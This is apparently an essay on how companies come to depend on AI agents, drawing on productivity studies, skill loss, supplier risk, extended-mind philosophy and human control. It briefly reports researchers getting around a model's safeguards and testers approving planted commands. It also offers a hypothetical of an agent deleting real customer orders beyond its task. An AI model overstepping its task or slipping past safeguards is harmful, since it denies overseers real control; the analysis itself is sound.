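A company can become dependent on agents even if none of its employees loses any skill. Suppose the online shop has ten developers who each complete 20 changes a month, and agents raise this to 40. Two developers leave, and the shop doesn't replace them because the other eight now complete 320 changes a month, well above the old total of 200. If the agents stop working, the eight are as skilled as before and go back to 20 changes each, or 160 in all. In the earlier formula, B is 200, A is 320 and U is 160, so the shop has lost 40 changes a month of unaided capacity (B − U).

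### From doing the work to supervising it

Most of the evidence on changing roles comes from interviews. According to MIT Sloan, researchers interviewed executives, managers and employees at more than 20 companies between 2023 and 2025. They asked about generative AI in general, which includes chatbots as well as agents. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) reports that the study found employees moving into supervisory roles. Armstrong and Shah's *Humans in the Loop* (2026), which summarises a three-year MIT project on the same subject, reports interviews and workshops with more than fifty companies.

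Supervisory jobs vary widely. MIT (2026) compares operators in nuclear power and aerospace, whose jobs are reputed to be interesting and well paid, with people who watch automated machines in factories, often for less money. Generative AI is creating a similar range. Some employees do tedious checks of what the AI has written, while others interpret information and troubleshoot, which takes more skill. A company whose employees do the more skilled work is probably better prepared to lose its agents, because troubleshooting keeps those employees in practice at part of the work.

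Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews about 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring, and said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles around AI. All the companies were Anthropic's customers, so the sample leaves out any that had tried AI and given up.

Reduced hiring makes a company dependent more slowly than layoffs do. The people who learned the work before agents arrived are still there and could take over. But if a tenth of them leave each year, 59% remain after five years and 35% after ten. Their replacements may be less able to take over, because agents do the simple tasks on which juniors used to learn. Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher, told Lenharo that he expects this in accounting and law as well as programming. A company with a good fallback today could therefore have a poor one in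 ten years without deciding to give it up.

### Output that outgrows review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of one company's output. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools without limiting their use.

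The average developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, did not rise. AI probably caused much of the increase, but perhaps not all of it. The researchers estimated a 1.46-fold increase in output by comparing developers before and after they adopted AI and adjusting for changes among colleagues in the same months. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once in early 2026. Better models may have contributed, but the data are not enough to separate their effect from other causes.

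The company's total pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The table applies the study's percentages to a company that starts with 100 pull requests.

| Pull requests | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |
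| Reviewed by software | 19 | 260 |

People reviewed more than before, but most of the extra reviews were approvals without comment. Reviewers may approve more readily out of habit, but here each reviewer also had twice as many pull requests. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew ninefold.

The flat revert rate is evidence that quality did not fall suddenly, but it is a weak test for slower damage. A change is reverted only if someone notices a fault and decides to undo it, and fewer people were reading the code closely. He and colleagues say that the revert rate does not capture defects, incidents or code that will be hard to maintain.

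The company's procedures also came to rely on AI. Late in the study, it began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. If the reviewing software failed while the coding agents kept running, nearly a third of new changes might have no reviewer, or have to wait for human reviewers whose workload had already doubled.

Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that a growing number of pull requests pushes developers to use AI for review. The study's results did not support the idea that AI review solves this volume problem.

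*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects at 224 organisations working on AI. People reviewed about 80% of ordinary pull requests, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traces of AI. This gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, to below 30%. Their rate was already low before agents, so agents cannot explain all of the difference between them and other contributors.

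### How much finished work depends on the agent

AI tools increase the amount of code developers write more than the amount of finished software they release. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, matching each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Together, code completion, interactive agents and agents that work alone raised commits, the small batches of changes that developers save, by 180%. The number of projects developers worked on rose by 50%, and releases, the finished versions they publish, rose by 30%.

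Demirer and colleagues attribute this narrowing to the stages that still need people, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. Suppose finished software depends equally on code and human review, both starting at 1:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

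The exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3. If an agent doubles the code and the amount of review stays the same, output rises by 21%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are invented, but the gain has an upper limit as long as review has any weight.

The extra code may also have been worth less. Demirer and colleagues looked at four app marketplaces and found more new apps, but no increase in the total use of new apps during their first three months. They could not tell whether the additional apps were poor or hard to find.

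Based on these results, if a company lost its agents and its developers returned to their old level of output, commits would fall by 64% (from 2.8 times that level) but releases by only 23% (from 1.3 times). The company would therefore think itself far more dependent on agents if it counted commits than if it counted releases. The smaller figure may be too optimistic, however, because people would have to maintain the code that the agents wrote.

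### Accountants who lost their software

In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) studied a company that removed a system its staff had come to depend on. The company, based in northern Europe, had nearly 1,000 employees and did accounting for other companies. The software used fixed rules and was not an AI agent, but like an agent it carried out a whole task.

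The task was to record how machinery, buildings and other assets lose value over time. In that country, the amount a company deducts in its accounts can differ from the amount it deducts for tax, and accountants have to track the difference from year to year. The firm adopted the software in 2008. Accountants entered an asset's price and a depreciation method, and the program did the calculations and produced a report laid out like the official tax form.

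The software was so reliable that the accountants stopped checking it and seldom looked at its explanations of the calculations. One stopped paying attention during training on new tax rules because the program would apply them anyway. The firm had appointed one employee to keep up with the subject and teach the others, but it never tested whether they had learned anything.

In 2015, managers replaced the program to simplify the firm's computer systems. The new system could not do this task, so the accountants had to use spreadsheets. The employee with the specialist knowledge disliked the decision and soon left. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking why figures did not match. The old program had been allocating the differences between the two sets of deductions, and nobody had taken over that step. One accountant said "we kind of didn't even know" that the software did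 it.

To trace the error, the firm had to hire consultants from the company that made the old software. Its accountants studied tax law, attended compulsory courses and wrote their own manuals. They also worked out how the old software worked from the reports it had produced. By mid-2017, their skills were clearly improving.

*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, an earlier paper on the case (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), describes one accountant who had forgotten how to do the task and another who had never done it by hand. The second is an example of skill non-formation.

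The evidence comes from people's recollections, and nobody tested their skill before or after. Only three of the people interviewed for the 2018 paper had worked with both systems. The firm used the software for over a decade according to the first paper, but for seven years according to the second. The evidence for the missing step is stronger, because outsiders noticed its effects.

Companies can misjudge how much skill their staff have lost if they check too early. On the first morning of an outage, the loss can look larger than it is. At this firm, though, an early check could have made it look too small, because reports were still going out and nobody had yet noticed the errors.

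### Developers who would not work without AI

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had trouble finding developers willing to work without AI. It had run the early-2025 experiment in which AI slowed experienced programmers down. For a second experiment, which began in August 2025, it recruited 57 developers to work on their own open-source projects. The developers submitted tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

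More developers than before declined to take part in METR's research because they did not want to work without AI. In surveys, between 30% and 50% of developers said they were withholding some tasks from the research for the same reason. One participant completed none of the tasks for which METR had prohibited AI.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which it names as another likely cause. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Doing such a task by hand would earn an extra $2,700 at the old rate and $900 at the new one, for 18 more hours of work. Someone who values their time at $100 an hour would accept that at the old rate but not at the new one, even if their opinion of AI had not changed.

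The pay cut could therefore have led more developers to refuse to take part and participants to hold back more tasks. But lower pay gives developers a reason to hold back a particular task only if they expect AI to save them time on it. METR's interviews and surveys suggest that this expectation was the main cause. To measure the effect of pay separately, METR could have randomly assigned developers to the two pay rates.

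Refusing to work without AI is also different from being unable to. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber, and someone used to Ubers can still walk. A developer's reluctance suggests that they would give up a large gain (A − B), but it is weak evidence of whether they have lost skill (B − U).

The missing tasks make that gain hard to measure. Developers who had also been in the first experiment took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, but both results were compatible with no effect. METR believes the true gain is probably larger, because developers held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. An employer that tries a day without agents could similarly overestimate how well it manages without them if staff leave the hardest jobs until the agents are back.

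### What outages can show

An unexpected outage avoids some of this selection, because workers do not choose when it happens. The best evidence comes from the call-centre study that Yao cites, in which workers kept some of their extra speed when their AI assistant was down. The assistant suggested replies, which the workers could read and learn from. The accountants could not see how their software did the work, which may be why they learned so little from it.

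Evidence on outages of AI agents is much scarcer, and most of it is anecdotal. People who are stuck are more likely to complain online than those who carried on working. Even accurate complaints do not show how much work a company lost, because a developer who postpones a repair until the agent returns loses time that day but may catch up by the end of the week.

Companies could learn more from their own records by comparing the work they finished in a week with an outage and in similar weeks without one. This would count postponed work as lost only if it was never done. They would also have to check for errors months later, since the accountants' mistakes took that long to surface. A short outage would still be weak evidence of what happens after permanent withdrawal, because people can wait a few hours for an agent but not years.

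### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, a government order cut off access to two AI models that people could use to run agents, both of which Anthropic had released on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US export-control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it had to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including US residents and its own staff. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

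CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, to whom the order did not apply, because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the directive to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software weaknesses. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same weaknesses. It publicly disagreed with the directive but complied.

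On 26 June, the government approved access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change.

Fable 5 came back with a stricter safety filter. Anthropic acknowledged that the filter would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic passed blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A company that had built a workflow around the original version might therefore have needed to test that workflow again.

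The case provides almost no evidence about lost skill. The models had been available for three days, which is too little time for people to forget how to work without them. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so developers could continue with an older one. They lost only the advantage of Fable 5 over the next best model, which would usually be much smaller than the advantage of having an agent over having none.

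It does show who controls access. A developer can stop an agent at any time, but cannot keep it running if the supplier withdraws the model, and the supplier may have no choice either. Customers outside the United States lost access because of a decision by a government they could not vote for. With more warning, Anthropic might have been able to separate users by nationality, but then some people in international teams would have kept the model while their colleagues lost it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide to the case, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality.

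### Switching costs and fallback suppliers

A company that can switch to another agent loses less when its first one is withdrawn. The developer in the earlier example closed 16 cases a day with an agent and 8 without. If a second supplier's agent lets them close 14, losing the first reduces their output by 2 cases a day instead of 8, once they know how to use the replacement.

Learning to use a replacement agent may take a while. At the company that He and colleagues studied, output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI, and the estimated gain reached 46% as they used it more. If everything a developer learned after adoption applied to only one product, switching would return their gain to 12% and cut their output by almost a quarter. If it all carried over, they would lose nothing. Both estimates of the loss assume that experience caused the later gain, but productive developers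 may simply have used AI more.

The company's developers had used a coding tool called Cursor, began using Claude Code in mid-2025, and lost Cursor in February 2026. Output per developer kept rising. But most of them had already moved to Claude Code, so losing Cursor was much easier than suddenly losing their main tool. The study counted use of either product as AI use and did not estimate how much the switch disrupted their work.

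A company also has to rebuild the setup around the agent, because its permission rules, written instructions and database connections may not work with another product. Someone then has to check that the new agent obeys the same limits. The accountants could at least see from old reports how the previous program had reached its results, but a software team that loses an agent may have only the code, with no record of why the agent wrote it that way.

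These costs give a supplier room to raise its prices. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues argue that a firm whose staff have lost a skill has little bargaining power with the company that automated that skill. The accountants' firm was still paying its old supplier for help after it stopped using the software. At the company studied by He and colleagues, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. At that level, doubling the price would add over $10,000 per developer each year, which the company might pay if switching suppliers would cost more.

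A second agent supplier protects a company best if it is unlikely to fail at the same time as the first. Suppose each is unavailable on 1 working day in 100. If their failures are unrelated, both will be down on 1 day in 10,000, or about once in 40 years. If a shared cause also stops both on 1 day in 1,000, the company will have no agent about once every four years.

The June suspension showed how a single cause could restrict both a company's main AI provider and its backup. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. A company that used Anthropic and kept OpenAI as its fallback could still use older models from either, but its access to the newest models from both depended on the same government.

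The best fallback depends on what has failed. An older model from the same supplier is probably the easiest to adopt, since existing settings are likely to work with it. It would have been enough in June, but it would not help if the supplier's whole service went down. A model that a company runs on its own computers would keep working in either case, though it might be less capable and the company would have to maintain it.

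People can also be the fallback, but a company needs enough of them. The shop's eight developers could still complete 160 changes a month without agents. If the shop had promised its customers 320, it would have to break that promise or hire more developers, who would need time to learn the code that agents had written.

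## Whether an agent is a tool, a part of the user or something else

Testing what people can do without an agent assumes that the agent is separate from them. Nobody measures what a worker can do without their own memory, because memory is part of the worker. Some philosophers argue that a notebook or a calculator can also become part of someone's mind. If an agent can too, withdrawing it would be more like injuring the user than taking away a tool.

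Suppose a manager gives an agent access to her mail and calendar. It sorts her messages, writes a summary each morning, drafts replies and books meetings. She reads the summary and the drafts, but she doesn't see most of the sorting or the messages the agent exchanges with other people to agree on meeting times.

### Ihde's four relations

The philosopher Don Ihde studied what particular devices do in people's lives and avoided general claims about "Technology". In *Technology and the Lifeworld* (1990), he distinguished four relations between people, technologies and the world. FutureLearn's *What can we learn from Don Ihde?*, part of a University of Twente course, gives a schema for each, with an arrow pointing to whatever the person is dealing with.

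| Relation | Schema | Everyday example | The manager and her agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embodiment | (human – technology) → world | Talking to someone through a phone | She writes to a client through the agent |
| Hermeneutic | human → (technology – world) | Reading a brain scan | She reads the summary to learn what is in her inbox |
| Alterity | human → technology (world) | Using a cash machine | She asks the agent why it moved a meeting |
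| Background | human (technology / world) | Warm air from the heating | The agent sorts mail while she does something else |

Embodiment, in which a tool works as part of its user, fits an agent least reliably. A phone transmits a manager's own words, whereas an agent writes new ones. If she tells the agent to accept a client's Thursday meeting and it adds only a greeting, she can keep her attention on the client. But if the draft also offers a discount, she has to stop and examine it.

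In a hermeneutic relation, a person interprets what a device displays. The morning summary differs from a brain scan because the agent has already interpreted the messages and decided which ones matter. Mykhailov (2025), in *Editorial for the Topical Collection "Postphenomenology in the Age of AI"*, discusses this problem for postphenomenology, the school of philosophy that grew out of Ihde's work. Every technology reveals some things and hides others, but with AI it is often impossible to trace how. A manager who reads that she has three urgent messages can't tell from the summary which other message the agent nearly marked as urgent.

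In an alterity relation, or relation of otherness, people deal with the machine itself. An agent answers them in sentences, where a cash machine only offers a few buttons. Mykhailov asks whether AI systems are "quasi-others" in a more radical sense than earlier machines, and describes research by Gerlek and Weydner-Volkmann on how people carry greetings and politeness over into their exchanges with ChatGPT.

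Braga (2024) explains that in background relations, devices create the setting in which people experience other things. For example, when an agent sorts a manager's mail without her seeing it, she notices only that her inbox is quiet.

A user can go through all four of Ihde's relations with technology in one morning. At nine she reads the agent's summary, and at ten she answers a client through the agent. Meanwhile, the agent sorts her messages in the background. At eleven another client phones to ask why nobody has answered his complaint. She finds that the agent filed it with the newsletters, and asks the agent why. The software stays the same, but her use of it changes. Ihde held that technologies have no essence apart from their use, and called this "multistability". According to FutureLearn, for example, inventors developed the typewriter and the telephone for people who were blind or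 hard of hearing, and other people soon used them for different purposes.

These shifts affect how well she can supervise the agent. She can correct a draft because she reads it, but she learns about a sorting error only if someone complains. A survey question about how closely she monitors her agent would combine these very different situations in a single answer.

### How technologies shape what people notice and choose

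Peter-Paul Verbeek, a philosopher who builds on Ihde's work, goes further. In *Expanding mediation theory*, he argues that technological mediation helps to make both the person and the world what they are. He rejects the natural idea that a technology stands between them and alters the view, like a tinted window, because it assumes that the person and the world are already complete.

Suppose the agent marks complaints as urgent and puts questions from junior staff at the bottom of the list. The manager answers complaints first, so clients learn that complaining gets a quick reply, and junior staff stop writing. After a year, her inbox contains little besides clients' problems and she sees herself as someone who solves them, although nobody decided that her job should change in this way.

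Researchers could easily test part of this by varying the order of messages at random and counting which ones she answers. No experiment could settle Verbeek's stronger claim that people and their world come into being through such relations, but even the weaker claim makes dependence harder to measure. Researchers who compare someone's unaided work before and after they used an agent assume that only the person's skill has changed. If the manager lost the agent, she might still have every skill she started with but not go back to advising junior staff, because she no longer thought of it as part of her job.

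Ihde's relations form a scale, from technologies that people experience as part of themselves to those they barely notice. Verbeek has added a relation at each end. The first is fusion, in which a technology merges with the body, as an implant does. The second is immersion, which a FutureLearn course describes as a technological background that interacts with people. The course also mentions augmentation, in which a device adds a layer to what someone sees.

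The agent's unseen sorting is closer to immersion than to Ihde's background relation. A radiator, which is in the background, gives off heat whether or not anyone pays attention to it. But if the manager ignores a colleague's messages, an agent that learns from her habits may rank them lower, which makes her even more likely to ignore them.

Philosophers use "intentionality" for the way a mind is directed at something. Verbeek (2008), in *Cyborg intentionality*, uses "composite intentionality" for cases that combine a technology's own directedness with a person's. The summary is an example, because the agent selects messages by its criteria and the manager then focuses on the selection.

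An agent's drafts can be hard to classify. Suppose a user wants to decline a lunch, the agent's draft also suggests meeting next month, and she sends it unchanged. She had not planned to suggest another date, but she let the suggestion stand. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, coin the word "midtended" for work like this, which falls between what a person intends internally and what they do by using outside things to extend their thinking.

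### Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that thinking can take place partly outside the head. They start with Tetris, a video game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can rotate a shape in their imagination, which takes about a second, or press a button and see it turn in about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a brain implant that rotates the shape as fast as the button does. Most people would count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking. The button does the same job, so Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to exclude it just because it is outside the skull.

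Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument from thinking to belief. Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that it is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes useful information in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address in it and goes there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. They argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides his behaviour as her memory guides hers.

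Otto's notebook has four features that support this conclusion:

- **Constancy:** He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
- **Access:** He can get the information without difficulty.
- **Trust:** He automatically accepts what he reads there.
- **Past endorsement:** He consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, which is why it is in the notebook.

Clark and Chalmers consider the first three conditions crucial. They are unsure whether the fourth, past endorsement, is necessary, since people may acquire some beliefs without ever consciously accepting them.

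Gertler, a critic of the theory, separates the claim about processing from the claim about belief and finds the claim about belief more contentious. The distinction is useful for thinking about agents because the manager's agent stores information and also uses it.

If her agent were part of her mind in this way, relying on it would be no more of a defect than relying on memory, which nobody regards as a weakness even though everyone would do far worse without it. But losing the agent would be more serious than losing a tool. Clark and Chalmers compare the effect of removing an external aid to that of removing part of the brain, and suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as wrong as interfering with the person.

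### Does the mail agent meet the conditions?

An appointment that the manager entered herself easily passes the test. If she always checks her calendar before making plans, can open it in seconds and trusts it, the entry works for her as the museum's address works for Otto.

Suppose the agent books a meeting for three o'clock while she is at lunch. The booking is in the same calendar and just as accessible, and she will trust it when she sees it, but she has never consciously accepted it. Clark and Chalmers left open whether a belief requires such acceptance. The question hardly matters for Otto, who fills in his notebook himself, but it may decide whether an entry made by an agent counts as her belief. Her behaviour matters too. If a colleague asks whether she is free at three and she says yes without looking, the calendar is not guiding her as a belief would.

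An agent could work unseen and still be part of the user. People don't observe their own memory at work, and Clark and Chalmers point out that much of thinking is unconscious. Results that never reach the manager are a bigger problem for this view. If the agent files a complaint with the newsletters and she never sees it, the complaint plays no part in what she does, so it makes little sense to say that she knows about it.

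*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* argues that people should not automatically accept what a language model produces, and that someone who uses one well therefore consults it without making it part of their mind. Under the condition of trust, the agent would then be part of a careless manager's mind but not of a careful one's. The testers who approved most of Anthropic's planted commands came closer to Otto's kind of trust than the few who blocked them. Overreliance could thus help an agent qualify as part of someone's mind, so qualifying does not show that the arrangement is good for them.

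That argument may set the standard of trust too high. Inga sometimes doubts her memory and checks an address. If her memory still counts as hers, a manager who normally trusts the calendar her agent keeps but checks a strange entry could also meet the standard. If the manager trusts the calendar but reads every draft with suspicion, only the agent's calendar work might count as part of her.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* prefers the term "AI extenders", from Hernández-Orallo and Vold, for systems that expand what people can do but that users need not trust automatically. These systems adapt to their users and have capabilities of their own, so they bring risks that notebooks do not, including manipulation through the extender.

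Another problem is that suppliers routinely update their models, as Anthropic did when it restored Claude Fable 5 with a stricter filter. After an update, the agent may rank the same messages differently without notice to the manager. Clark and Chalmers reply to a similar worry about Otto that the mere possibility of tampering doesn't matter, since a surgeon could also tamper with Inga's brain, but surgeons rarely do so. *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability* (Oliveira, 2025) proposes maintainability as a further condition for an extended mind. Otto can correct an entry or copy his notebook into a new one. The manager can correct a booking and write down her preferences, but she can't repair the model or keep last month's version if the supplier withdraws it.

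The agent also takes steps that she never considered. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) discuss a related case, a chatbot that answers questions by looking up passages in 58 of Clark's publications. They ask whether those publications have become part of the language model's extended memory. Smart, the lead author, argues that they have not, because a separate program starts the search and gives the model the results, whereas Otto opens his notebook himself. The three call this the agency problem and disagree about how much it matters.

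The paper discusses a helper called George who looks things up for Otto. George might still be part of an extended system centred on Otto if he responds to Otto's requests, or watches him closely enough to anticipate what Otto needs to know. An agent that finds a contract just before a manager's meeting resembles George. But when a client writes to ask for a meeting and the agent replies with a time, the process starts and ends with the client, and the manager may have no part in it.

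Approval prompts can make the user part of the agent's process, rather than the agent part of the user's. In Smart's analysis, the chatbot's model could just as well be a component of the program that calls it, since the process starts and ends with that program. Similarly, when the agent starts a task, asks the manager for permission and then finishes it, she supplies one step in its process. In that case, it would be odd to call the agent an extension of her mind.

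### Support or another agent

Clark expects AI to extend people's minds. Downes quotes an interview in which Clark says that outside information counts as part of the mind if it is properly integrated with what the brain knows, and that people will get used to this as they adopt more personalised AI. Clark's view fits the manager's calendar better than the agent's negotiations with her clients.

In *What Generative AI Reveals About the Human Mind* (2024), Clark contrasted human brains, which learn by acting and seeing what happens, with the AI of the time, which was trained on text and had only "a kind of verbal fossil trail" of other people's actions. He thought that systems able to act and learn from the effects would come closer to people's grip on the world. An agent that sends an invitation, receives a refusal and proposes another time has some of this ability. It still lacks other things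 Clark listed, such as bodily needs, but it already resembles an assistant more than a notebook.

An agent could be an assistant and still be part of the manager's mind. Clark and Chalmers allow that someone's beliefs might be partly in their secretary, accountant or partner, and mention the basketball coach John Wooden, whose wife remembered people's names for him. But even if Wooden's knowledge of names extended to his wife, her decisions didn't become his. If she had accepted a dinner invitation for both of them without asking him, nobody would have said that he had decided to go. Similarly, an agent could hold some of the manager's beliefs about her schedule, but any bookings it made without being asked would still be its own actions.

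Imagining the Digital Future's *AIs Are Not Jobsian Bicycles of the Mind* argues that AI assistants are neither tools nor parts of the user. Steve Jobs called the computer a bicycle for the mind, and a cyclist stays completely in control. On this view, an assistant that hears everything and gives advice all day is an influential outsider that its user does not control. The outsider comparison fits the mail agent's unseen work better than its calendar, which the manager can read and change.

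Other critics of the extended mind call notebooks and similar aids scaffolding. Scaffolding lets a builder reach higher but doesn't become part of the builder. The comparison fits the agent's summaries and drafts well, because they support decisions that the manager still makes. It fits bookings less well, because the agent makes those itself.

Researchers in distributed cognition study how people and objects do a piece of thinking together, so they don't have to decide whether an agent is a tool or part of the user. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* explains that this research is about how a group coordinates the work, while the extended-mind theory is about whether an aid belongs to one person's mind. In the manager's office, this approach would show that scheduling now depends on her, the agent, the calendar and the clients. That is enough to plan for an outage, but not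 to decide whether taking the agent away would wrong her.

*Instrumental succession* takes the strongest position, arguing that people and AI are already merging because language models consist of patterns from human thought. But library books also contain human thought, and borrowing one does not make it part of the borrower's mind. To be part of the manager's mind, her agent would have to be connected to her thinking in particular.

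No single label fits everything an agent does. The calendar it keeps can work like the user's memory, and its drafts can work like scaffolding for the user's own writing. When it makes bookings without being asked, it can be more like a human assistant.

### Is dependence bad in itself?

Pavanini (2024), in *Postphenomenology and Human Constitutive Technicity*, argues that technology has always shaped what human beings are. If so, people were never self-sufficient, even before AI, and dependence on technology in general is hard to condemn. But this does not show that any particular dependence is harmless, and the views above differ on what could make it bad.

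| How one sees the agent | What could make dependence on it bad |
|---|---|
| Part of the mind | Someone can damage, alter or remove it |
| Scaffolding | It gives way, or stops people learning to do without it |
| Another agent | It serves someone else's interests |
| A mediator, as in Verbeek's theory | It makes its users into people they would not want to be |

Only the last of these could apply to an agent that is always available, well chosen and loyal. The others depend on circumstances, which can matter less than people expect. The developer in the earlier example closed 10 cases a day before adopting an agent, and afterwards closed 16 a day with it and 8 without it. If the agent is unavailable for a fraction f of days, the average is 16 − 8f, which stays above the original 10 until the agent is unavailable on three quarters of days. Fragile dependence can therefore still raise average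 output. It is more dangerous when one failure can do great harm, as when a doctor has to work unaided, or when the agent never comes back.

Whether someone chose to be dependent also matters, but unchosen dependence is not always a problem, since nobody chooses to depend on memory. People object when someone else makes the choice for them, or when they agree to one thing and get another. The manager agreed to have her mail sorted, but not to a job that consists of complaints. If her employer had imposed the agent, the sorting would not have been her choice either.

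A supplier could exploit the user even if the agent works perfectly and she wanted it. Autonomy's *The ethics of extension* warns that people are extending their minds into devices that companies own, monitor and partly manipulate for their own purposes. For example, a supplier could have the agent book client lunches at restaurants that pay the supplier for bookings. If the agent is separate from her, this is a conflict of interest, like a secretary taking bribes. If it is part of her mind, the supplier is interfering with her thinking, which seems worse.

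To see whether dependence is bad in itself, suppose a manager has an agent that never fails, that she chose knowing how it would affect her, and that nobody can turn against her. If she forgets how to arrange a meeting by herself, it is hard to say what she has lost.

Suppose a colleague's father dies, and a manager's agent writes a letter of condolence that comforts the colleague. *A Typology of Human-Technology Relations* would object to the agent writing it. The paper distinguishes instruments, which people use with skill, from devices, which deliver a result while hiding how they produce it, and companions, which stand in for a human presence. It argues that devices encourage dependence because they spare people the need to make an effort or to understand. It is most critical of letting AI stand in for one's own presence, especially in writing, because writing cultivates attention and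 understanding. Part of the point of a letter of condolence is that the manager spent time thinking about her colleague.

This is mainly an objection to delegating the letter, and it applies whether or not she could have written it herself. Someone who struggles with words might also think harder about a colleague when writing with an agent's help than when copying a phrase from a card. Dependence adds a further loss if she can no longer write such a letter, because she can't choose to do it herself. That loss would remain even if the agent were perfectly reliable, but it matters only for things she has reason to do herself. Arranging meetings is probably not one of them. Deciding which of her staff deserve her attention may be, and the agent already does some of that each time it sorts her mail.

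## Who is in control and who is responsible

Suppose the online shop's developer asks an agent to remove old test orders from the database. The agent writes a script and asks for permission to run it. The prompt shows only the script's name, and the developer approves. The script deletes the test orders and 300 real ones, because it selects orders by a discount code that some customers had also used. The developer could have refused permission or stopped the agent at any moment, but it is less clear that they controlled what it did, or how much they are to blame.

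### Why the power to stop is not yet control

Stopping an agent prevents harm only if a person notices the problem, understands it and acts in time. If each of these steps succeeds half the time, a stop key prevents one harmful action in eight. The developer didn't notice the problem because nothing in the prompt looked wrong, and the orders were gone by the time customers complained.

Starting from the debate about autonomous weapons, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that being "in the loop" is not enough for control. A person may be able to influence one part of a process but not the part that matters most morally, or may have too little information to do more than press a button when a light comes on. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* adds that people use automated systems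 because getting a complete picture themselves would take a long time. Developers who use AI agents have the same problem, since reading every script would use up much of the time the agents save.

The developer also asked the agent only to remove test orders, and never decided that a discount code should identify them. Chai and Railton (2025) point out in *Agency in Humans and AI* that leaving such choices to an agent makes it useful but reduces the user's control.

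Even someone who understands a system may not be free to overrule it. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) describes NarxCare, a system that predicts whether a patient who requests opioids might be addicted. It screens the patient's whole history of medication purchases, which can include painkillers for a pet. A doctor who knows about the pet can still prescribe opioids, but doctors who prescribe more than the system advises risk losing their licence and even prosecution.

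The ability to take over can also fade, as Bainbridge argued. The theoretical paper *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) criticises accounts of human control for treating this ability as always available.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt their two conditions for meaningful human control from a theory by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza. In that theory, people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A severe phobia can stop the process from responding to reasons, and brainwashing can stop it from being the person's own.

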